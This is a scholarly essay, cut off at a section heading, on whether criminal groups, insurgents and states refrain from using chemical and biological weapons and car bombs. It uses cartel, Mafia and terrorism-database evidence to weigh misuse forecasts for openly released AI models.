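# Do criminals, insurgents and rogue states hold back from dangerous new weapons? The record, and what it implies for openly released AI models

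## What counts as self-restraint, and how to recognise it

Criminals, insurgents and hostile governments leave many dangerous weapons unused, and occasionally they announce it. Rebel armies have signed pledges to give up landmines. A faction of Mexico's Sinaloa drug cartel declared a ban on fentanyl, a synthetic opioid that kills in tiny doses. Scholars of crime and civil war have several theories of why such groups might hold back, and some good reasons to doubt that they often do. The practical question is whether the people best placed to abuse a dangerous tool hold back when it becomes easy to get.

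That question now arises for artificial intelligence. An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and its developer cannot recall it. A misuse forecast estimates how often, or how badly, people will use an AI model to do harm. Some people expect dangerous groups to avoid weapons that would bring ruin on themselves, or to stop others from using them. If those people are right, misuse forecasts should come down.

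The expectation mixes two kinds of behaviour. Self-restraint means that an actor who could use a weapon or method decides not to, or limits its use, for reasons of its own. Policing means that a group forbids others (members, rivals, independents) to use it and punishes those who do. A gang boss who decides that his own men won't use a poison does not restrain a criminal who works alone unless the gang also polices outsiders.

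### Four explanations of non-use

An actor shows self-restraint when it could have used a weapon and stood to gain from it, but chose not to. Non-use is broader and means only that the actor did not use the weapon, whatever the reason. The actor may have lacked the skill, money or materials, or had no need for the weapon because rifles and bribes already got it what it wanted. Somebody outside may also have stopped it by seizing the materials or arresting the one competent chemist.

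A group may leave a dangerous tool unused because it lacks the skill, has no need of it, is stopped by others or chooses not to use it. The record looks the same in all four cases, but the outcomes differ once the tool becomes easier to obtain. A capable AI model may supply the missing skill. Researchers call this uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than without it. A group that had no need of an expensive weapon may find a use for a cheap one. Outside prevention also weakens, since nobody can confiscate a file that thousands of people have already copied. A deliberate choice might last, provided the reasons for it remain.

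Even someone who knows the trade can find it hard to tell the explanations apart. In the 1960s the economist Thomas Schelling asked in *Crime and Economics* why American organised crime had moved into gambling but left illegal abortion to individual practitioners. One possible answer was that no woman is a regular customer in the way a gambler is, so the business had less to offer a syndicate. Another was that customers kept their dealings secret, even from close friends. A third was that illegal abortions killed so many women that syndicates may have feared the blame, which would make staying out a case of self-restraint. Schelling concluded that probably nobody knew which reason was crucial.

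When police seize a weapon in a raid, that is outside prevention. But a gang that has a weapon and leaves it unused because it expects a ferocious police response is restraining itself, even though its reasons are selfish. One test is to ask whether the gang would use the weapon if it had no such response to fear. If so, it was holding back; if not, it either had no need for the weapon or objected to it on principle.

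### Why a dangerous actor might hold back

The best-developed theory of self-restraint concerns drug cartels and the police. In *Logics of Violence in Cartel–State Conflict* (2017), the political scientist Benjamin Lessing observes that almost every drug-trafficking organisation in the world faces repression, often a lot of it, yet very few attack the state systematically. Most traffickers hide, and when the police find them they run or surrender peacefully. Lessing argues that their behaviour depends on what triggers the repression. Under conditional enforcement, a state punishes one kind of conduct much harder than the rest, which gives traffickers a reason to avoid it.

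Suppose a cartel gains G from killing a policeman. It loses H to the state's response if it kills him, and L to ordinary drug enforcement if it does not. The cartel does better by holding back when H − L is greater than G. A government that hunts all traffickers with full force raises L until it equals H, and so spends a great deal of money removing the cartel's reason to hold back. The punishment also has to fall on the group that broke the rule. If the police crack down on every cartel whenever anyone kills, a peaceful cartel gains nothing from being peaceful.

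Lessing's model adds corruption. Police who can arrest a trafficker can also take a bribe to let him go, and a harsher crackdown raises the bribe they can demand. At some point a cartel may do better by threatening the officers while it negotiates. Lessing therefore expects cartels to fight back where corruption is rampant and repression depends too little on whether they use violence. *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars* compares crackdowns in Mexico and Brazil over the same six years. Violence between cartels and the state rose nine-fold in Mexico and fell by two-thirds in Brazil, where the authorities had switched to conditional repression. Mexico once had a crude version of this policy. According to InSight Crime's *Can Governments Deter Violence Committed by Crime Groups?*, an account of Lessing's work, groups that paid their bribes and avoided bloodshed faced no repression, until democratisation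 disrupted those arrangements in the 1990s and President Felipe Calderón later declared war on all the groups at once.

Comparing Mexico and Brazil can't settle a causal question, because the two countries differ in many other ways. It would help to compare the same groups under different governments, and an observation by Vanda Felbab-Brown, a scholar of organised crime, comes close to doing so. Keith Humphreys, a professor of psychiatry at Stanford and former White House drug-policy adviser, quotes Felbab-Brown as observing that the traffickers who operate in the United States are often the same groups that operate in Mexico, yet in the United States they hold out their hands for the handcuffs. This is an expert's impression with no count behind it, but it suggests that restraint depends on the setting at least as much as on the group's character.

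Conditional enforcement works only if the state notices the forbidden act and knows who did it, which is a weakness when it comes to new tools. The killing of a policeman is hard to miss, but someone who gets a harmful answer from an AI model on a private computer may leave nothing for the state to react to until much later.

Many armed groups also depend on people outside the group for support, shelter or money. Yellen and Akerlof (1993), in *Gang behavior, law enforcement, and community values*, model American street gangs around this dependence. Police solve crimes largely through tips from residents, so a gang that controls a neighbourhood limits its violence and keeps outside gangs away, and in return the residents keep quiet. Yellen and Akerlof note two limits to this argument. Residents also keep quiet because they fear reprisals, so a gang can keep them silent through terror instead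 of good behaviour. The argument also hardly applies to isolated criminals, who know that nothing they do individually will change what the neighbourhood thinks.

Sometimes the pressure comes from family. Freeman and Casij Peña (2023), in *Negotiating with organized crime groups*, report that wives and children helped to promote talks and carried messages between the authorities and biker gangs in Oslo, and between the government and street gangs in El Salvador.

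Criminals may also hold back for business reasons. In Schelling's example, a hijacker may be tempted to kill the truck driver, who could testify. Only the hijacker benefits from the killing, but the public outrage and extra policing that follow hurt other criminals too. A single organisation that ran all the hijacking would bear all of that harm itself, so it would have reason to forbid the killing. Economists call this internalising a cost. Schelling thought the point important but "not a decisive argument", and he expected it to apply only to some criminal trades.

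Fear of retaliation restrains anyone an enemy can find and hurt. It should have a strong effect on a government, which has a capital city and an army to lose, and on a gang with known territory and nearby rivals, but the least effect on a person acting alone whom nobody can identify.

Moral and religious rules could restrain even an actor who expects no punishment. They are also the hardest motive to verify, because a group that holds back for practical reasons has a strong incentive to claim it is acting on principle. The best evidence is that the group kept a rule when breaking it would have been to its advantage.

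### Who could make others obey

Most of these motives influence a leader. To restrain the rest of the group, let alone outsiders, someone has to give an order and punish those who ignore it. Schelling believed a large criminal organisation could do this, but the economist Peter Reuter looked for such organisations and found few.

In the mid-1970s Reuter and Jonathan Rubinstein studied New York's illegal bookmaking, loansharking and numbers games (a kind of lottery), which, according to official accounts, the Mafia controlled. They found many small, often short-lived businesses, and large parts of each market that anyone could enter without facing threats. One group of sports bookmakers tried to fix prices but failed because it could not identify and coerce all the other bookmakers its customers could turn to.

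Reuter set out the reasons in the National Institute of Justice's *The Organization of Illegal Markets* (1985). An illegal business has no audited books to show a lender and no court to enforce its contracts, and every extra employee is a possible informer. It cannot advertise, so customers trust the individual seller rather than the firm. This weakens Schelling's argument that a big criminal firm would behave better to protect its goodwill. Violence doesn't solve the problem either. A gang can threaten a numbers seller who meets customers face to face, but a bookmaker who works by telephone is hard to find. A gang large enough to frighten off every challenger may also spend the monopoly's profits on wages. Its leader can later save money by relying on reputation instead of soldiers, but the reputation attracts the police. Reuter accepted that single groups had controlled some markets in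 the past, chiefly where they could buy protection from one centralised police force.

Schelling saw a version of this limit when he wrote that no syndicate could corner the sale of cigarettes to minors, because any 21-year-old can buy a packet and pass it on. A ban on a weapon is similarly hard to enforce if everyone has the weapon. Enforcers can control the heroin supply at poppy fields, refineries or border crossings, but a downloaded AI model doesn't pass through any of these.

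Many modern drug syndicates may lack the internal discipline to enforce a ban even on their own people. *How Similar Are Modern Criminal Syndicates to Traditional Mafias?* (Reuter and Paoli, 2020) compares newer syndicates with five old ones: the American and Sicilian Cosa Nostras, the Calabrian 'Ndrangheta, the Chinese triads and the Japanese yakuza. The old mafias have ranks, ruling bodies, initiation rituals, and norms with set penalties. Recruits join for life and in principle may not refuse an order. Reuter and Paoli then ask whether the newer syndicates are organisations as the sociologist Max Weber defined them, with a closed membership and a chief who enforces the rules. The prominent Colombian drug syndicates and almost all the Mexican ones do not meet this definition. They have no clear line between members and everyone else and no formal chain of command, and they hold people through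 family ties, money and violence. "Money does not breed loyalty," Reuter and Paoli observe. The exception in Latin America is the Primeiro Comando da Capital, a prison gang from São Paulo with a detailed code of rules and sanctions.

Reuter and Paoli note that even in the old mafias, leaders rarely try to control how their members make money. A boss could forbid a profitable and dangerous trade, and the members would have sworn to obey, but such an order would be unusual.

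Christopher Blattman (2025), in *Criminal malpractice*, loosely sorts city crime by how organised it is. Bogotá and New York have mostly individual offenders and small, transient groups. Other cities have neighbourhood cliques, small criminal firms that compete violently, or warring confederations of gangs. A few have city-wide cartels, with councils or informal institutions that settle disputes. Only these cartels look able to enforce a ban across a whole city. Blattman finds that they emerge slowly, if at all, often after years of bloodshed and often because officials tolerated or helped them.

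Schelling's argument leaves out that strong organisation, which would let crime bosses forbid an outrage, can also let them commit one. Lessing distinguishes threats against individual police officers from what he calls violent lobbying, in which traffickers use spectacular terror to make national leaders change the law. All traffickers benefit if the law changes, so each would rather let another group take the risk, and cartels at war with one another seldom manage such a campaign. Lessing found violent lobbying more prominent in Colombia, where the cartels began the conflict united in a mutual-protection organisation, than in Mexico or Rio de Janeiro. So when feuding gangs abstain from terror, the reason may be that none of them wants to take a risk that would also benefit its rivals.

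### Five questions for every case

Announcements of restraint are cheap, and non-use has several causes, so each case needs the same examination.

1. **Could the actor do it?** Earlier use, a stockpile or trained people are good evidence. Without some such sign, non-use shows nothing about choice.
2. **Did someone decide against it?** The best evidence is an order, a recorded argument among leaders, or testimony from a person who was in the room.
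3. **Who enforced the decision?** It may have been the leader, the group's own gunmen, its neighbours or the state. The answer also shows how far the decision reached, and whether it bound anyone outside the group.
4. **Did it hold?** A rule that lasts while it costs nothing is weak evidence. The better test comes when the group is losing, or when a rival starts to profit from the forbidden thing.
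5. **What ended it?** A change of leader, a split, a new enemy or a better price each point to a different reason why the rule had existed.

The second question will often go unanswered. Historians of the Sicilian Cosa Nostra can draw on long statements by senior members who became state witnesses. Reuter and Paoli point out that almost nothing comparable exists for the Mexican syndicates, so there is better evidence for a reported Cosa Nostra ban than for one by the Sinaloa Cartel.

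A case from the drug trade shows how to apply the questions. The United Wa State Army, an armed group in Myanmar that became a major producer of opium and heroin, banned opium growing in its territory in 2005. It clearly could have carried on, and its leaders clearly made a decision. Their reason is less clear from Reuter and Paoli's account. Two other armed groups had already issued bans, the United States had named the Wa army a drug "kingpin" in 2003, and the Burmese government let Wa leaders put their drug money into legal business. The army enforced the ban itself by forcibly moving many opium-farming villages from the hills to the river plains. The ban was still in place in 2017, when United Nations monitors found hardly any poppy fields in the Wa region. Over the same years, however, opium production in Myanmar as a whole rose from 310 tons to 550, with the new poppies growing outside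 Wa territory.

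## How often armed groups have used chemical and biological weapons

Famous cases are a poor sample because historians write about the cult that released nerve gas in a subway, or the rebels who publicly gave up a weapon, and have little reason to write about the many armed groups that never considered using or renouncing such weapons. So before turning to particular groups, it helps to know how often armed groups in general have used chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. This category includes tear gas as well as nuclear bombs.

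Armed groups have seldom used chemical or biological weapons. The Global Terrorism Database, a worldwide list of attacks, contains 181,691 incidents from 1970 to 2017. Of these, 433, or about one in 420, involved chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, according to *Breaking taboos* (Asal, Avdan and Ackerman, 2023).

That list leaves out plots that never became attacks. The best source for those is a database kept by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. As of January 2025, it held 593 events from 1990 to 2024 in which ideologically motivated people outside government control used CBRN weapons, tried to, or took steps towards doing so (Binder 2025, *Foundational Datasets*). Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. The agents killed at least 546 people, or about 16 a year worldwide, and at least 5,845 people were injured. Binder confirmed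 deaths from the agents in only 65 of the 284 attacks, though for 28 attacks there was not enough public information to count the dead. The total number of deaths in the database's events is much higher, at 980 for 1990 to 2020. The difference is probably people killed by blast or bullets in the same attacks.

More than four-fifths of the attacks involved a chemical agent, and only 28 involved a biological one. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt has used a toxin, a poison produced by a living thing, rather than a germ. The last radiological attack or attempt was in 2009.

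### Three surges and a long decline

Events of all kinds rose rapidly in the early 1990s and have generally declined since about 2000. The last year with more than ten events was 2017. Binder finds three surges in attacks, each confined to one place and one movement: the Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan in the early 1990s, al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, from 2014 to 2017. Since 2021 every attack in the database has been in Ukraine or Russia.

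At least 122 of the 284 attacks happened in the time and place of an active insurgency, in countries including Afghanistan, Cambodia, Colombia, Iraq, Sri Lanka and Syria. Binder notes that insurgents often have more resources than terrorist groups and a more stable place to work, and he criticizes researchers for treating insurgent and terrorist use as the same thing for decades. The distinction matters for judging restraint because a single rate for "armed groups" averages over insurgent armies, which may use gas against soldiers for a military purpose, and small terrorist cells, which are more likely to want it for the fear it causes.

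It also averages over groups that contributed very unequally. A few organisations produced the surges, so the yearly totals mostly reflect what those few did and give little idea of how many other groups considered such weapons and decided against them.

### How an event gets into the database

START's event database grew out of Profiles of Incidents involving CBRN and Non-state Actors (POICN). *Pick Your POICN* (Binder and Ackerman 2019) introduced that earlier database with 517 events. Binder and Ackerman built it because most scholarship on the subject relied on theory or on a handful of prominent cases. It includes only deliberate acts that involved actual, planned or threatened violence and that no state directed.

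*Speaking Truth to Sources* (Ackerman and Pinson, 2016) explains how POICN's researchers decided what to believe. They collected news stories, court documents and government reports on each incident, and graded every source for objectivity and competence. A source with a low grade on either did not count as corroboration. Several articles from one publisher counted as a single source, and two sources with the same bias did not count as independent. The researchers then rated each event mainly by how many independent sources supported it. They used a separate code for events whose nature stayed unclear even when nobody disputed the facts. In one such case, dozens of people had died of a disease, but the researchers had too little evidence to tell whether it was a natural outbreak or an attack.

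The ratings affect the results. Ackerman and Pinson compared the first 449 incidents, from 1990 to 2010, with only the well-sourced ones among them, and the share that ended in an arrest differed by 13 percentage points. Including the weakly sourced reports more than doubled the number of weapon possession cases in Russia and Eastern Europe.

Some counts are probably too high. Ackerman and Pinson note that governments can exaggerate terrorism to justify pursuing an enemy. Of the 24 events in China, 22 come from one set of government reports about one group in 1998. Private organisations had counted 76 chemical attacks by the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria by October 2017, but Leitenberg (2018) warns in *A Review of the Question of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD) Terrorism* that this figure may be substantially inflated. It relied on claims by the Syrian government and the Islamic State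 itself, both of which gained from exaggeration, and international investigators confirmed only a handful of the alleged mustard-gas attacks. Asal and colleagues cite a count of 37 for much the same campaign.

Events missing from the database are harder to spot. START uses only public material and does not interview investigators. Journalists are less likely to report a foiled plot than an attack, and less likely to report either from places where few of them work. The United States accounts for 125 of the 593 events, perhaps partly because American courts publish more than most. All 22 anti-abortion events in the database are attacks, compared with only 2 of the 22 right-wing events. Some anti-abortion extremists probably planned such attacks and gave up, but their plans were never reported.

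START can correct some of this. Its researchers revisit earlier years as new information surfaces, and they have begun a separate database of purely criminal cases, which the main one mostly excludes. But no database of incidents can include the clearest cases of self-restraint, in which a leader thinks about poison gas, rejects it and never mentions it again.

### The plots that plotters dropped

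The 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned are the closest the database comes to recording such decisions. If many of the plotters had given up because they found the weapon repugnant or feared the consequences, that would be good evidence of restraint.

In 12 of the 32 cases Binder describes, the same people went on to plan a conventional attack, which suggests that they still wanted to kill and had only changed the means. A British couple dropped a plan to use the toxin ricin in 2016 and turned to a bomb. In Sydney in 2017, a cell that took directions from an Islamic State controller in Syria gave up on a chemical attack and tried to place a bomb on an aircraft. When that failed, they went back to the chemical plan, which is hard to reconcile with any objection to the weapon itself. The authorities then stopped them.

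The other 20 cases are more ambiguous because Binder reports no confirmed conventional plot after them. The plotters may have had second thoughts about violence, run out of money, lost interest or gone to prison. The true number who switched could also be higher than 12. Binder thinks many successful conventional attackers may have looked into a CBRN attack first and given up the idea, though nobody has demonstrated this.

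I therefore see the abandoned plots as evidence of difficulty, or of a preference for bombs, much more than of restraint. Binder suggests in a footnote that a government might prefer to leave such plotters struggling with chemicals, since pushing them towards bombs could make them more dangerous. That only makes sense if chemical plots are more likely to fail.

Police work affects the figures too. Events that never reached an attack rose fairly steadily from 1990 to 2005, fell sharply, then rose again from 2008 to 2012 and from 2015 to 2020. Binder thinks these changes followed changes in enforcement. If so, the number of known plots may partly reflect how hard the police were looking.

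### Which insurgents pursue these weapons

Counting events cannot explain why one group pursues a weapon and a similar group does not. Palestinian Islamic Jihad took up CBRN weapons in 2001 and later dropped them, while the Popular Resistance Committees, a group of similar size and age in the same territory, never pursued them. *Breaking taboos* tries to explain such differences statistically.

Asal and colleagues followed 140 insurgent organisations from 1998 to 2012. Each group's fighting with a government caused at least 25 battle deaths in at least one year. *CBRN Activity and Attacks by Insurgent Organizations* (Asal, Rethemeyer and colleagues, 2015) had already used the same sample. For each year, the researchers recorded what a group was like and what it did, and took its CBRN activity from POICN. They then used logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome,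 to see which features predicted CBRN activity in the following year.

Their main finding was that groups that had attacked cultural heritage sites were more likely to engage in CBRN activity. They reasoned that a group willing to wreck a revered monument for publicity would also be willing to break the taboo on poison. For a group with no allies, the chance of CBRN activity was less than 1% if it had not attacked such a site and almost 6% if it had. For a group with more than ten allies that had attacked one, the chance was nearly 50%.

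That last number is weak evidence. Only eight groups in the data attacked heritage sites, in 11 group-years altogether, so the estimate for a group that did this and also had more than ten allies rests on very few cases. The data also end before the Islamic State's chemical campaign began. A taboo is also only one possible explanation for the result. Groups that attack monuments want attention, and most insurgents may not have used poison because they had no use for that kind of attention.

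The finding about allies is better supported, since earlier work also found it. The chance of CBRN activity was 25 percentage points higher for the best connected groups than for the least connected. Asal and colleagues think allies pass on materials and skills, but also arguments that make forbidden methods seem legitimate. Groups in richer countries and in deadlier wars were also more likely to pursue the weapons. A group's size, age, control of territory, religious ideology and range of fundraising crimes made no significant difference.

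The researchers expected state-sponsored groups to pursue CBRN weapons more often, because a sponsor can supply money and expertise and frees a group from depending on a local population. Asal and Ackerman had found no such effect in earlier work and speculated that sponsors might be holding groups back. In the new study, sponsorship mattered in only one version of the model, where it added less than one percentage point to the likelihood of pursuit. This result is consistent with sponsors restraining the groups they support, but equally consistent with sponsors not caring either way.

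Other researchers reached different conclusions using the CBRN Terrorism Database, which covers 1990 to 2016 and draws partly on POICN. In their models, religious groups were more likely to pursue CBRN weapons, even when the researchers excluded chemical weapons, while national wealth made almost no difference. Another analysis found that the strongest predictors were acting alone, having an Islamist ideology and living in a country with little ethnic diversity.

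These results contradict *Breaking taboos* on both religion and wealth, partly because the studies compare different people. Asal and colleagues looked only at insurgent armies, so an individual with ricin could not appear in their data. The results also depend on how studies classify ideology. Anti-abortion attackers are often classified as "single-issue", and reclassifying them as religious removes support for many of the earlier findings.

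Findings have changed even within the same research programme. In 2015, START's *New study examines factors contributing to CBRN pursuit* reported that groups pursuing these weapons appeared to be unusually lethal, well connected and based in wealthy countries. The later *Breaking taboos* no longer included lethality among the factors. I wouldn't use any of these models to predict the behaviour of a particular group, but in all of them interest in CBRN weapons is uncommon and unevenly spread.

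### What a low count can show

Lack of skill surely explains some of the rarity. Binder finds that these actors generally lack significant chemical or biological skills, which fits the near-absence of biological attacks. But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation, because many groups could carry out crude chemical attacks, and those are rare too.

Ackerman, Bale and colleagues (2014), in *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries*, suggest three motives for avoiding even the crude methods. Many groups fear alienating their supporters or a state sponsor, which would be self-restraint. Many also don't need anything else, because explosives are already familiar and usually do more damage. And terrorists share the public's dread of contamination. Refusing to handle a poison out of dread is also a choice, but better training might change it.

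Ackerman and colleagues note that groups have also rarely attacked chemical plants, although they could do so with ordinary weapons. They conclude that most violent groups care less about causing mass casualties than many analysts assume. The record since then fits this reasonably well. Leitenberg recalls that after Aum's attack in 1995 and the American anthrax letters of 2001, senior public figures predicted a mass-casualty chemical or biological attack within five or ten years, but none occurred.

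So the low count is a good reason to reject forecasts that assume every violent group would use these weapons if it could, but it is much weaker evidence that groups hold back. Ackerman and colleagues concede that, without informants or interrogations, it is very hard to explain why a particular group did or did not adopt a weapon. The surges also count against any general rule of restraint, because insurgents in Iraq and Syria repeatedly turned to chemicals when they were at war and could get them.

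Ackerman and colleagues expect that if the weapons became easier to make, the small set of groups that really want them would succeed more often. They think the likely result is crude attacks that kill dozens, hundreds or at most thousands of people, rather than a contagious disease that kills millions. START's figures can't be used to test this for the newest AI models, because the version online at the start of 2026 was last updated on 31 December 2024.

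## Crime groups and car bombs: Medellín, Sicily and Mexico

Any large crime group can build a car bomb. In February 2009 masked gunmen took about 268 pounds of commercial explosive from a single storehouse in Durango, Mexico. Bunker and Sullivan (2013) estimate in *Cartel Car Bombings in Mexico* that this was roughly ten times the charge in the car bombs the cartels were using. Lack of skill may explain why poison gas is rare, but it does little to explain why crime groups hold back from car bombs.

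The Medellín cartel, the Sicilian Cosa Nostra and several Mexican cartels have all set off car bombs and, at some point, stopped. Why they stopped affects how likely they are to start again. A group that follows a standing rule against car bombs should keep to it even when it is losing, but one that only learned from a crackdown may return to them once the memory fades or the state changes its behaviour.

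### Medellín: a campaign that won concessions

Pablo Escobar, who led Medellín's cocaine traffickers, wanted Colombia to stop extraditing traffickers to the United States. The law on extradition kept changing through the 1980s, so he had reason to think violence could influence it. In April 1984 his assassins murdered the justice minister, Rodrigo Lara Bonilla. The president, who had opposed extradition, then promised to restore it. That November a car bomb exploded outside the American embassy in Bogotá, apparently as a warning to US drug agents. Regular car bombing began in January 1988, when the rival Cali cartel bombed the building where Escobar's family lived and permanently damaged his daughter's hearing.

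The worst period followed the August 1989 assassination of Luis Carlos Galán, the favourite in the coming presidential election and a supporter of extradition. President Virgilio Barco declared war on the cartel and extradited traffickers by executive order. On 23 August the cartel announced a "total war" against the government, hostile journalists and the judges involved in extradition, according to *Medellín Cartel*, a profile by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP). Bunker and Sullivan cite an estimate of 205 bombings, most of them small, between then and mid-December. In November a bomb destroyed an airliner, killing 110 people. César Gaviria, who had replaced Galán as candidate, had been due to take the flight. On 6 December a vehicle carrying 1,100 pounds of dynamite blew up outside the Bogotá headquarters of the DAS, the state intelligence agency, killing nearly 60 people and injuring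 about 1,000.

Gaviria won the election, and in July 1990, shortly before he took office, Escobar's group declared a truce. The new government offered leniency to traffickers who gave themselves up. Escobar then kidnapped well-known journalists and members of leading families to improve his terms, and the government bargained with him for months while insisting there was nothing to negotiate. A new constitution banned extradition, and in June 1991 Escobar surrendered to a prison he had largely built for himself. He ran his business from there for about a year, and the bombing campaign paused.

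The bombing resumed after Escobar had a disloyal associate murdered inside the prison. The government tried to move him somewhere more secure, and he escaped in July 1992. A bomb killed ten people in Medellín that December, another killed 21 near a Bogotá bookshop in January 1993, and a third killed 11 at a Bogotá shopping centre in April. Many of the earlier bombs had targeted police, but the last ones hit civilians while Escobar was on the run and afraid for his life.

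Lessing (2017), in *Colombia*, explains the pause and its end through conditional enforcement. The surrender policy let the state credibly promise gentler treatment to traffickers who gave up violence, and Medellín's members left the state alone in return. On this account, Escobar held back only as long as the offer stood, because once the government withdrew it he had nothing left to protect.

A police unit called the Search Bloc killed Escobar on 2 December 1993. Declassified files obtained by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, show that the task force hunting him had shared intelligence with a leader of Los Pepes, a secret group that attacked Escobar's associates and their property. According to InSight Crime (2023), Medellín recorded 5,793 homicides in 1993, or 323 per 100,000 inhabitants.

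Later traffickers could draw more than one lesson from this. Escobar died hunted by two governments and his own former partners. But Lessing (2012), in *The Logic of Violence in Criminal War*, argues that he had good reason to expect violence to work. The Colombian state had recently offered generous settlements to guerrillas it could not defeat, and the comfortable terms of Escobar's surrender suggest he was right. The Cali cartel, which preferred bribery, faced far less repression and gained from his downfall. But when its donations to President Ernesto Samper's campaign became public, the government went after its leaders too.

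The strongest evidence of restraint comes from the United States. Medellín and Cali both sent killers to New York and Miami during their war, and both could have sent bomb-makers. Bunker and Sullivan found no record of either cartel using a car bomb in the United States. They think fear of an overwhelming American response, and of its consequences back in Colombia, probably deterred even Escobar. The cartels may also have found guns sufficient for killing rivals in American cities. Even so, they behaved very differently in the United States than at home, as Felbab-Brown observed of Mexican traffickers.

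### Sicily: two crackdowns and two silences

Cosa Nostra had used a car bomb and then gone quiet long before its most famous attacks. On 30 June 1963 a car bomb meant for a rival mafioso killed seven police officers and soldiers at Ciaculli, outside Palermo. The police arrested more than a thousand suspects, the Mafia's ruling commission dissolved itself, and many bosses fled. The organisation was feuding openly again by the end of 1969, but it did not kill a senior magistrate with a car bomb until 1983, when it murdered Rocco Chinnici.

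In January 1992 Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of hundreds of Mafia members from a mass trial in Palermo. In a thesis on the attacks that followed, Anselmi dates the bombing season from 12 March, when Cosa Nostra murdered Salvo Lima, a member of the European Parliament. In May a bomb under a motorway killed Giovanni Falcone, the judge most closely associated with the trial, along with his wife and three bodyguards. In July a car bomb killed his colleague Paolo Borsellino and five of his escort.

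The state responded by extending a strict isolation regime to Mafia prisoners, sending thousands of soldiers to Sicily and, in January 1993, capturing Salvatore Riina, the boss who had ordered the campaign. In response, his allies moved the bombing to the mainland. They killed five people near the Uffizi gallery in Florence in May 1993 and five more in via Palestro in Milan in July. They also damaged two ancient churches in Rome on the night of the Milan attack. In January 1994 they tried to blow up a group of military police outside Rome's Olympic stadium, but the detonator failed and they did not try again.

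Two things happened at about the same time, and either could explain why the bombings stopped. The police arrested the men running the campaign, including the Graviano brothers in January 1994, Leoluca Bagarella in 1995 and Giovanni Brusca in 1996. Meanwhile Bernardo Provenzano, Riina's old partner, was taking control and wanted the organisation out of sight. There is better evidence for his decision than for most of this kind, because Antonino Giuffrè, one of his closest lieutenants, became a state witness in 2002. Giuffrè described a deliberate policy of submersion, in which members avoided conspicuous killings and went back to quiet business with contractors and politicians.

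The low-profile policy extended to ordinary crime. While Provenzano was still a fugitive, the Mail & Guardian quoted a witness who said that one Mafia family was rethinking its demands for protection money because the police had arrested so many collectors. The newspaper already questioned how long the policy would last, given Provenzano's age and poor health.

The quiet has lasted. No bombing campaign followed Provenzano's arrest in April 2006, and Matteo Messina Denaro, who had helped to organise the 1993 attacks, did not start another before his own arrest in January 2023. He was free all that time, so his inaction is some evidence of a choice. The state's pressure may even have eased. In *The Decline of the Italian Mafia*, Paoli reports a common view among Italian officials, campaigners and journalists that the fight against the Mafia weakened sharply after its peak in the early 1990s.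 However, the Mafia also had less to fight with as it became smaller and poorer, so its decline may explain part of the quiet.

Whether state concessions helped bring about that quiet is still disputed. In November 1993 the justice minister, Giovanni Conso, let the isolation regime lapse for more than 300 prisoners, and later said he had hoped to prevent further massacres. Prosecutors accused senior police officers of negotiating with Cosa Nostra, but Italy's highest court definitively acquitted the officers in 2023.

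### The American Mafia's supposed ban

The American Mafia is the crime group most likely to have had a standing rule against bombs, because its members had sworn to obey. Writers on organised crime often repeat that the families forbade bombs because a bomb might kill bystanders and enrage the public. They usually add that the murder of Frank DeCicco broke the rule.

DeCicco, the second-in-command of New York's Gambino family, had helped John Gotti kill its boss, Paul Castellano, in December 1985 without permission from the other families. On 13 April 1986 a car bomb in Brooklyn killed him. Gotti, the main target, was not there. Mafia members who later testified for the government said that the bosses of the Genovese and Lucchese families had ordered the killing. They had chosen a bomb partly so that suspicion would fall on Sicilian gangsters, whom people thought more likely to use one.

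That detail is the best evidence that some such custom existed, since the disguise made sense only if New York gangsters did not expect bombs from one another. It also shows that the custom was weak, because the two men who ignored it were among the bosses who would have had to enforce it.

The rule is hard to find outside New York. The Cleveland Mafia killed its rival Danny Greene with a car bomb in October 1977, after a feud with dozens of explosions. In March 1981 a nail bomb on his porch killed Philip Testa, the boss of the Philadelphia family. Testa's successor had the bomber murdered a year later, but in revenge for killing a boss rather than for using a bomb. The reputed ban was probably a local habit that suited the New York families, who shared one city and wanted no more attention from the police. Bombs don't belong on a list of weapons that criminals have reliably outlawed.

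### Mexico: an explanation from 2020

In *Why Don't Mexico's Cartels Use Vehicle Bombs?* (January 2020), the intelligence company Stratfor argued that Mexican cartels had the means, motive and opportunity to use vehicle bombs but held back because indiscriminate killing would alienate the local people whose tolerance they need. It said the cartels also wanted to avoid the fate of Escobar, whom the authorities labelled a narcoterrorist, tracked down and killed.

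The cartels' earlier record was already a poor fit for this. In June 1994, only six months after Escobar's death, a car bomb outside a Guadalajara hotel killed at least five people at a party attended by a trafficking family. Bunker and Sullivan think the Tijuana cartel was probably responsible. They link the long gap in car bombings that followed to a lull in its war with the Sinaloa Cartel, rather than to anything the state did.

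The next wave began in Ciudad Juárez on 15 July 2010. Gangsters dressed a wounded man in a police uniform, reported that an officer had been shot, and detonated a car when help arrived, killing four people. Bunker and Sullivan list about 20 car bombs up to the end of July 2012, including some that failed or that the police defused. The bombings then stopped, just after a presidential election that many people expected to bring a softer policy. But the new president continued to target cartel leaders, so a softer policy is not an obvious explanation, and nobody has established the cause. Bunker and Sullivan had thought a decrease unlikely.

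The cartels avoided large bombs in those years. Their bombs were mostly small and aimed at the police, and together they hurt fewer people than one grenade attack on a holiday crowd in Morelia in 2008, which killed eight and wounded more than 100. Bunker and Sullivan wrote of a "firebreak" against much larger bombs, which might outrage the public, bring a harsher crackdown and draw in the United States. Phillips (2018), in *Terrorist Tactics by Criminal Organizations*, found that Mexican groups usually aimed their bombs at the authorities or at rivals, whereas terrorist groups are known for attacking random civilians.

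Isolated cases continued. The police found a car packed with explosives in Ciudad Juárez in 2015. *Mexican Cartel Strategic Note No. 27* (Sullivan and Bunker, 2019) describes a pickup truck containing explosives that appeared outside an oil refinery in Salamanca in January 2019, shortly after a banner had threatened the president. In 2020 it would have been fair to say that cartels used car bombs rarely and kept them small.

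### Drones, mines and bigger bombs

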